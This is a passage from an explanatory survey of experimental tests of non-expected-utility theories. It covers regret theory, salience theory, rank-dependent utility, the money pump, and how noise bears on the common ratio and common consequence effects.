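Other early experiments varied the overlap between winning tickets. In 1988, Loomes compared a 40% chance of a variable prize with a 60% chance of £12. When the two bets won on different tickets, a prize of £17.52 made them equally good. When the £12 bet won on all of the other bet's tickets and 20 more, the prize had to be £22.58. Regret aversion implies this increase, because the variable prize gains most when it is compared with nothing, as it is when the bets win on different tickets.

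But the display had changed too. In the first version the £12 was in one column, covering 60 tickets. In the second it was in two, one for the tickets on which both bets won and one for the other 20. Starmer and Sugden reported in 1993 that people give an event more weight when a display splits it in two, which is called an event-splitting effect. Regret theory can't explain this effect, because dividing a state in two leaves the sum unchanged. Bleichrodt, Cillo and Diecidue (2007), in *A Quantitative Measurement of Regret Theory*, write that event splitting could explain a substantial part of the evidence for the theory. A fairer test puts the £12 in two columns in both versions and changes only the overlap.

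Starmer and Sugden returned to the cycles in 1998 to test rival explanations. *Transitivity in health utility measurement* reproduces the answers of 90 people to one set of three choices: ten made one cycle and three made the opposite one. Careless answers could explain this imbalance. Of the 77 people with transitive answers, 59 were one changed answer away from the more common cycle and only 18 from the rarer one. If everyone was equally likely to slip on each choice, slips alone would produce the cycles in a ratio of roughly 3.3 to 1, almost exactly the ratio observed. Researchers have often taken such an imbalance as a sign of real intransitivity because they assumed that careless answers would produce both cycles about equally often. The count is consistent with the cycles being mistakes but doesn't show that they were. Birnbaum and Schmidt (2008) found no consensus that any situation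 produces substantial violations of transitivity.

### Measuring regret and predicting cycles

One way to test regret theory is to measure each person's v and check whether it predicts their choices. Bleichrodt and his co-authors were the first to measure the theory this way, with 82 students in Rotterdam, 56 of whom remained in the analysis. They began by finding a series of amounts equally spaced in utility. For the first step after €200, they looked for the amount x at which a student was indifferent between a one-third chance of x, otherwise €40, and a one-third chance of €200, otherwise €100. Replacing the €200 with x gave the next amount, and so on. The median series was €200, €390, €610, €810, €1,000 and €1,220. They then varied the probabilities to find how much a gap of several steps counted relative to a gap of one.

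Under expected utility, gaps of one to five steps should count 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. The median results were 1, 1.53, 2.25, 3.18 and 4.33. Bleichrodt and colleagues classified the curve as convex for 30 subjects and concave for 12, and the median curve grows steeper after the first step. But regret aversion requires a two-step gap to count for more than two single steps, and at the median it counted for much less. Even the five-step gap counted for less than five single steps. Small sums may arouse no regret, or subjects may have started from a probability of one half and adjusted too little, which would bias the figures downwards. One of three consistency checks also failed.

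The estimates still predict a version of the Allais choices, but a weaker one than people show. They imply that 54% of these students would take a sure 2,400 in the first choice and 64% would take the riskier option in the second. Kahneman and Tversky found 82% and 83%.

Baillon, Bleichrodt and Cillo (2015), in *A Tailor-Made Test of Intransitive Choice*, used similar measurements to design choices that should make each person's preferences cycle. Earlier experiments gave everyone the same options, which might miss the range where a particular person is intransitive, so this one took the prizes from each subject's own utility scale. In one set, the first act beat the second by two utility steps in one state and lost by one step in each of the other two. The remaining pairs had the same pattern, so anyone with a regret-averse v should have cycled.

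Hardly anyone made the predicted cycle. Of the 50 students in the analysis, 35 had a convex v, as regret aversion requires. Yet across 14 sets of choices, the predicted cycle made up on average 4% of responses and the opposite cycle about 6%. When the researchers simulated regret-averse people who made errors, cycles always exceeded 25% of responses and reached about half in the more realistic cases. Noise is therefore not a good defence of the theory. A better defence is that Baillon and colleagues measured v with two-prize acts but tested its predictions with more complicated three-prize acts, where people may fall back on rules of thumb. Among the subjects whose v was clearly curved, those with more convex functions made more of the predicted cycles, but even they made few. Rank-dependent weights estimated from the same answers predicted the choices better, though not perfectly.

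### Correlation and salience theory

Comparing options state by state can produce cycles, and it also implies that the correlation between options should matter. This second prediction attracted new interest after Pedro Bordalo, Nicola Gennaioli and Andrei Shleifer proposed salience theory in 2012. In this theory, people pay most attention to states in which the two prizes contrast sharply, and a $100 gap stands out more between $0 and $100 than between $1,000 and $1,100.

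In a smooth version of the theory, v(x, y) = s(x, y)[u(x) − u(y)], where s measures the contrast between the prizes and doesn't depend on their order. This is a special case of the general form of regret theory. It also implies regret aversion, because s is higher for a wider gap. The utility gap from x to z is the sum of the gaps from x to y and from y to z, and v(x, z) gives both parts the higher weight. In the 1982 version of regret theory, by contrast, only the utility difference matters, not the level of the prizes. Both theories predict that the correlation between the options affects choice, so an experiment that changes only the correlation can't easily decide between them.

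Bordalo and his co-authors found that the Allais switch largely disappears when one draw settles both options, as salience theory and regret theory both predict. Event splitting also predicts this. In the joint table, the safer option's 11% chance of $1 million occupies two columns, one for ten tickets and one for the last ticket, which may make it look more attractive. Moritz Loewenfeld and Jiakun Zheng, in *Salience or event-splitting?*, separated the effects of correlation and splitting in the Allais choices and in another kind of choice that researchers had used to support salience theory. Once they controlled for splitting, they found no consistent effect of correlation. This is a serious problem for regret theory too, because without that effect its explanation of the Allais choices loses what distinguishes it from weighted utility.

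### The money pump

Even if people do choose in cycles, many economists think a rational person would not. Suppose someone owns act A from the table above. They would pay a dollar to exchange it for B, another to exchange B for C, and a third to exchange C for A. They would then own A again but have three dollars less, and a trader could repeat the exchanges.

Loomes and Sugden replied in 1987 by extending the theory to choices among more than two acts. They showed that in the extended theory a person with cyclic pairwise preferences does not keep trading around the cycle forever and cannot be bankrupted by a money pump. Pairwise preferences apply when only two acts are on offer. Someone who could still end up with any of three acts should compare each with both of the others.

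Averaging v over the alternatives is a simple way to do this. A beats C by 13 to 12 and loses to B by the same margin. Each of the other two acts also wins one comparison and loses one by that margin, so all three have the same average and the person has no reason to pay to exchange one for another. The person also wouldn't plan to end up with A minus three dollars, because an act that pays less than another in every state always has a lower average. Sugden (1993), in *An axiomatic foundation for regret theory*, later gave axioms under which the preference between two acts also depends on the other acts available.

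The reply works for a person who knows which exchanges are coming. If the trader reveals the offers one at a time, the person may treat each as a separate choice and pay for a full round before noticing. They will then stop only if they still count the acts they have given up as alternatives, much as Machina's reply about plans requires people to still count risks that have passed. The experimental evidence for cycles gives reason to doubt that people do this, because subjects produce cycles by judging each pair in isolation, without keeping the wider set of options in mind.

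## How the theories have fared in experiments

Machina, Chew, Quiggin, and Loomes and Sugden all had the Allais choices in mind when they built their theories, so those choices can't show which theory is right. Experimenters have had to look for choices on which the theories disagree. More recently, they have asked whether the Allais choices reflect people's preferences, and whether people still violate independence when the numbers differ from Allais's.

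### The shape of the indifference curves

Machina's Hypothesis II implies that indifference curves fan out over the whole triangle, including the top, which the Allais choices don't test. Chew and William Waller designed a fuller test in 1986. They started with a choice between a middle prize for sure and a gamble between the best and worst prizes. They then mixed both options with a large chance of the worst, the middle or the best prize, which moves the pair towards the bottom right, bottom left or top corner. An expected utility maximiser makes the same choice in every version. If the curves fan out, people should be most cautious near the top.

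Indifference curves often do not fan out across the whole triangle. In 1989 Colin Camerer tested pairs of lotteries from many parts of it and found fanning out in some places and fanning in elsewhere. One description of such results is mixed fanning, in which the curves get steeper as lotteries improve from poor to middling, then flatter again near the best prize. Of the three numerical examples compared earlier, only the rank-dependent one made a person much less cautious near the top, so the evidence favours rank dependence on this point.

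Weighted utility implies betweenness, so its indifference curves must also be straight. Camerer and Teck-Hua Ho concluded in 1994 that people widely violate betweenness, though less systematically when they see a mixture as a two-stage lottery. The direction of the violations is less clear. McGranaghan, Nielsen and colleagues note in *Connecting Common Ratio and Common Consequence Preferences* (2026) that people tend to like mixtures in some studies and dislike them in others.

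Violations of expected utility also cluster near the triangle's edges. When John Conlisk moved the Allais lotteries slightly into the interior in 1989, the systematic switching disappeared. Harless and Camerer (1994), in *The Predictive Utility of Generalized Expected Utility Theories*, found the same contrast across many experiments. Expected utility fits better when both lotteries in a pair have the same possible prizes, as they do in the interior, and poorly when one lacks a prize the other offers. A weighting function that is steep near 0 and 1 and almost straight in between would produce this pattern. Theories whose indifference curves change slope gradually across the triangle have more difficulty explaining it.

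### Does a prize's weight depend on its rank?

The results so far favour some kind of probability weighting, but they don't show that weights depend on rank. Bernheim and Sprenger (2020), in *On the Empirical Validity of Cumulative Prospect Theory*, tested rank dependence directly. They took lotteries with three prizes, raised one prize and measured how far they had to lower another to leave a person equally well off. Keeping the probabilities the same, they then changed the third prize enough to change its rank and measured again.

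For example, suppose a lottery offers a 40% chance of $30, a 30% chance of $24 and a 30% chance of $18, and the $24 is raised by a dollar. With u(x) = x and the inverted-S weighting function that Tversky and Kahneman estimated in 1992, lowering the $18 by about 35 cents cancels the gain. If the $30 is replaced with $21, the $24 becomes the best prize and gets more weight, so it takes a reduction of about 68 cents to cancel the extra dollar. If weights don't depend on rank, the reduction should be the same in both cases.

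Bernheim and Sprenger found no evidence that rank mattered. An earlier draft, *Direct Tests of Cumulative Prospect Theory* (2019), put the changes in relative weights between −3% and +3%, whereas the example requires the relative weight almost to double. Rank would also make no difference if the weighting function were a straight line, but the subjects' responses to changes in probability ruled that out.

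The 1979 version of prospect theory doesn't solve the problem. It assumes that people weight each probability separately, which implies that they will violate dominance in particular ways, and further tests did not find those violations. Bernheim and Sprenger suggest instead that people dislike complexity. Their subjects preferred a two-prize lottery to a similar one that split a prize into two nearby prizes with the same average.

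Defenders of rank dependence reject the test. Abdellaoui, Li and colleagues (2020), in *A Defense of Prospect Theory in Bernheim & Sprenger's Experiment*, argue that it captured heuristics instead of preferences. A subject might notice that both lotteries contain the third prize with the same probability, ignore it, and so give the same answer whatever that prize is. Bernheim, Royer and Sprenger (2022), in *Robustness of Rank Independence in Risky Choice*, examine several concerns about the experiment and stand by its result. Wakker (2023), in *A criticism of Bernheim & Sprenger's (2020) tests of rank dependence*, repeats the objection about heuristics and also disputes that the test was new. In a later note, Wakker (2024) accuses Bernheim and Sprenger of fallacies and miscitations.

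The objection about heuristics is plausible, but it works only if people cross out shared prizes in this experiment and not in the Allais choices. Crossing out whatever two options share is what the independence axiom recommends, so someone who always did it would never show the common consequence effect. People could treat the two cases differently, since the displays differ, but then which theory looks right depends on the format of the question.

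### Fit and simplicity

Researchers can compare how well whole theories predict choices, instead of testing one assumption at a time. A theory that permits more patterns of choice will fit more of the data whether or not it is true, so a fair comparison has to penalise flexibility. Researchers also have to decide how to treat answers that a theory forbids. Suppose someone answers ten questions and expected utility allows only two patterns, the left option every time or the right option every time. Hey (1999), in *Comparing Theories*, points out that one left and nine rights seems closer to expected utility than ten alternating answers, although both are failures in a simple count.

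Camerer and David Harless applied a statistical method that accounts for such differences to 23 data sets with several thousand choices. Mixed fanning, prospect theory, expected utility and expected value offered the best trade-offs between fit and simplicity, and the choice among these four depends on how much one values simplicity. Weighted utility and rank-dependent utility were not among them.

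Orme and Hey (1994), in *Investigating Generalizations of Expected Utility Theory Using Experimental Data*, asked people 100 questions on two occasions. For many subjects, they could not show that several of the newer theories were better than expected utility. They assumed that people make mistakes more often when the options are close in value, whereas Camerer and Harless assumed that people make mistakes equally often on every question.

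Later comparisons of the theories have given more support to probability weighting, but they have not supported a single theory for everyone. Harrison and Rutström (2009), in *Expected Utility Theory and Prospect Theory*, let expected utility and prospect theory each account for a share of the choices and found support for both. Harrison and Swarthout (2016), in *Cumulative Prospect Theory in the Laboratory*, found that rank-dependent utility described their subjects' choices better than cumulative prospect theory did, because many subjects did not treat losses as a separate category.

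Joshua Peterson and colleagues ran a much larger contest in 2021, with about 10,000 choice problems. They used machine learning to find the best utility and weighting functions instead of assuming particular formulas. The models that predicted best let these functions vary with the choice problem. This agrees with regret theory's idea that an option's value depends on the alternative. But the models were far more flexible than regret theory, so their success is weak evidence for the theory's formula.

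### Preference or noise

People often answer the same question differently when they see it again, and this inconsistency could produce a common ratio effect by itself. Suppose an expected utility maximiser gets 100 units of utility from $3,000 for sure and 90 from an 80% chance of $4,000. Each time this person compares two options, a random error shifts the difference in utility by up to 20 units in either direction, with all sizes equally likely. They choose the sure $3,000 in 75% of comparisons, because only an error of more than 10 units against it changes the choice.

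Dividing both winning probabilities by four reduces the values of the options to 25 and 22.5. An error of only 2.5 units is then enough to make the person choose the riskier option, so they choose the safer one just 56% of the time. If the errors are independent, 33% of such people switch from the safer option to the riskier one, and only 14% switch from riskier to safer. An experimenter would report a common ratio effect, although everyone's preferences satisfy independence.

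In *Distinguishing Common Ratio Preferences from Common Ratio Effects Using Paired Valuation Tasks*, McGranaghan, Nielsen and colleagues (2024) tried to avoid this problem by asking people for amounts of money instead of choices. One question asks what sure amount is as good as an 80% chance of a given prize. The other asks what amount, at a 25% chance, is as good as a 20% chance of that prize. Under expected utility the two answers should be equal, and errors should cancel out on average if they are as likely to raise an answer as to lower it. They found no systematic preference for the common ratio pattern among 900 participants. They also gave the same people ordinary choices and showed that noise could produce the common ratio effect in people without the preference.

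In *Robust Testing of the Allais Paradox by Paired Choices vs. Paired Valuations*, Echenique and Tserenjigmid (2026) reply that noise can distort valuations too. If utility is the square root of money, an 80% chance of $100 is worth 8 units of utility, the same as $64 for certain. An error of one unit up or down produces answers of $81 or $49, which average $65. In the scaled-down question, the same error has four times the effect, so the answers are $144 or $16, which average $80. The averages differ even though the preferences satisfy expected utility. In this example, however, the bias would create a common ratio effect, so it can't explain why McGranaghan and colleagues found none. Under other assumptions about the errors, the averages shift the other way.

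Echenique and Tserenjigmid also question the model of noise. If a person's utility function varies from moment to moment but they always maximise expected utility, dividing the probabilities by four does not change how often they choose the safer option, so the usual comparison of choices is unbiased. Echenique and Tserenjigmid propose a stricter test for readers who prefer the earlier model. It counts an effect only if most choices favour the safer option in the first pair and the riskier one in the second. The noise in the example above would not produce an effect by this test, because 56% of choices in the second pair still favour the safer option. By this standard, 41% of 143 experiments collected by Pavlo Blavatskyy and co-authors show the common ratio effect and 7% show its reverse. In the data from the 2024 experiment, each appears 10% of the time.

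McGranaghan and colleagues point out that the stricter test is less reliable when people's preferences differ. Suppose that 60% of subjects value the sure amount 20 units above the gamble, while the other 40% value the gamble 40 units above the sure amount. With the same errors as before, 60% choose the sure amount in the first pair. After scaling, the first group chooses the safer option 62.5% of the time and the second group 25% of the time, which gives 47.5% overall. The majority choice therefore switches from the safer option to the riskier one, even though every subject is an expected utility maximiser.

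Testing each person separately avoids this problem. Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and colleagues, in *Common Ratio and Common Consequence Effects Arise from True Preferences*, had 115 students make each choice 11 times and recorded how long they took. People tend to decide faster when they have a clear preference. Suppose that within every time limit a student has chosen the sure amount at least as often as the gamble, and within some limits more often. Then any model in a wide class that fits the student's data must give the sure amount the higher utility, whatever the form of the noise. A bare majority of choices isn't enough to establish a preference. One student chose the riskier option in 6 of 11 repetitions, but the response times did not reveal a preference.

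The method revealed a preference in almost 90% of cases. In the three common ratio sets, between 9% and 14% of students preferred the gamble to the sure amount, but between 52% and 65% preferred the riskier option after the probabilities were scaled down. The common consequence effect was smaller and appeared in two of three sets, where the share preferring the riskier option rose from 37% to 52% and from 34% to 53%.

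This is good evidence that noise does not explain every Allais choice. But some of the lotteries were close to the classic examples. One set offered 16 Swiss francs for sure or an 80% chance of 21, and then a 25% chance of 16 or a 20% chance of 21. The experiment does not show how far the effects extend beyond lotteries like these.

### Away from the famous numbers

Researchers have often reused the same probabilities. Kahneman and Tversky's appear in 48 of the 143 common ratio experiments, and Allais's appear in 34 of the 81 common consequence experiments that Blavatskyy and co-authors collected. According to McGranaghan and colleagues, switches in the expected direction in common ratio experiments exceeded opposite switches by 30 percentage points with Kahneman and Tversky's probabilities and by 19 points with others. For the common consequence effect, the difference was 17 points with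 Allais's probabilities and −3 points with others.

Their own 2026 study covered a wider range, with 2,102 participants and 20 combinations of probabilities. In each combination, they asked people to compare a sure amount with a gamble, the same sure amount with a mixture of the two, and scaled-down versions of the sure amount and the gamble. For each pair they found the prize H that made the options equally good. In one combination the results were:

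| Comparison | Safer option | Riskier option | Average H |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | $15 for sure | 50% chance of H | $38 |
| Mixed | $15 for sure | 10% chance of H, 80% chance of $15 | $29 |
| Scaled down | 20% chance of $15 | 10% chance of H | $33 |

A higher H means that people are more cautious. Under expected utility, all three amounts should be equal. The fall from $38 in the original comparison to $33 in the scaled-down one is a common ratio effect. H rises from $29 in the mixed comparison to $33 in the scaled-down one, where an 80% chance of nothing replaces the shared 80% chance of $15. This is the opposite of the common consequence effect, which would make people less cautious. People also accept a lower prize in the mixed comparison than in the original, which implies that they prefer some mixtures of the sure amount and the gamble to either one alone.

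The same pattern appeared over much of the range. The common ratio effect was modest and disappeared when the researchers scaled the probabilities down only a little. The common consequence effect was small when the original gamble had a high chance of winning, and reversed when that chance was 30% or 50%. People liked mixtures in most combinations, but hardly at all near the numbers traditionally used in experiments, which may be why earlier researchers missed the pattern. The overall results were the same when people made ordinary choices as when they gave valuations.

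Individuals varied a great deal. The most common pattern combined a common ratio effect, a reversed common consequence effect and a liking for mixtures, but it made up only 15% of observations. Both effects appeared together in the traditional direction in 21% of observations. Some of this variation was noise, since people often gave different answers when they valued the same lottery twice.

These results are a serious problem for weighted utility, which implies betweenness. Betweenness requires the original and mixed comparisons to give the same H, but in the table they differ by $9. Regret theory also predicts the same H for both comparisons if people treat the two options as separate draws. Hypothesis II also fails, because it does not allow the reversed common consequence effect. The results are consistent with Machina's more basic assumption of smooth preferences, which allows curves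 of many shapes.

Rank-dependent utility is more flexible, since it allows H to be lower in the mixed comparison than in the scaled-down one if the weighting function rises more between 10% and 20% than between 90% and 100%. The usual inverted-S function does not do this, but another function might. Fitting all 20 combinations with one function is harder. In their Appendix G, McGranaghan and colleagues let the weighting function take almost any shape, including jumps near 0 and 1. Cumulative prospect theory, which is the same as rank-dependent utility when there are no losses, still had an average squared error of 11.0. Weighting each probability separately gave an error of 21.7, which is worse than guessing the overall average every time.

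The researchers' own model, called upside potential, had an error of 3.5 with three fewer parameters than the flexible version of cumulative prospect theory. It values a gamble at its expected utility plus the product of the total chance of winning anything and the probability-weighted value of the winnings. In a simple version that measures both expected utility and the value of winnings in dollars, a sure $15 is worth 15 + 1 × 15 = 30, and a 50% chance of $40 is worth 20 + 0.5 × 20 = 30. The mixture in the table, with H at $40, has an average payoff of $16 and a 90% chance of winning, so it is worth 16 + 0.9 × 16 = 30.4. The mixture is worth more than either because it keeps most of the safety of the $15 and adds some chance of the larger prize.

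This is a form of quadratic utility, the class that includes Machina's 1982 formula. His formula squares one average, which implies that people dislike mixtures, whereas the new version multiplies two different averages and so allows people to like some mixtures. But McGranaghan and colleagues built it after seeing the data, and it needs a rule for which prizes count as winning. It also implies that people become more cautious towards the top of the triangle, which their experiment did not test. Older evidence of fanning in there suggests that the model may fail.
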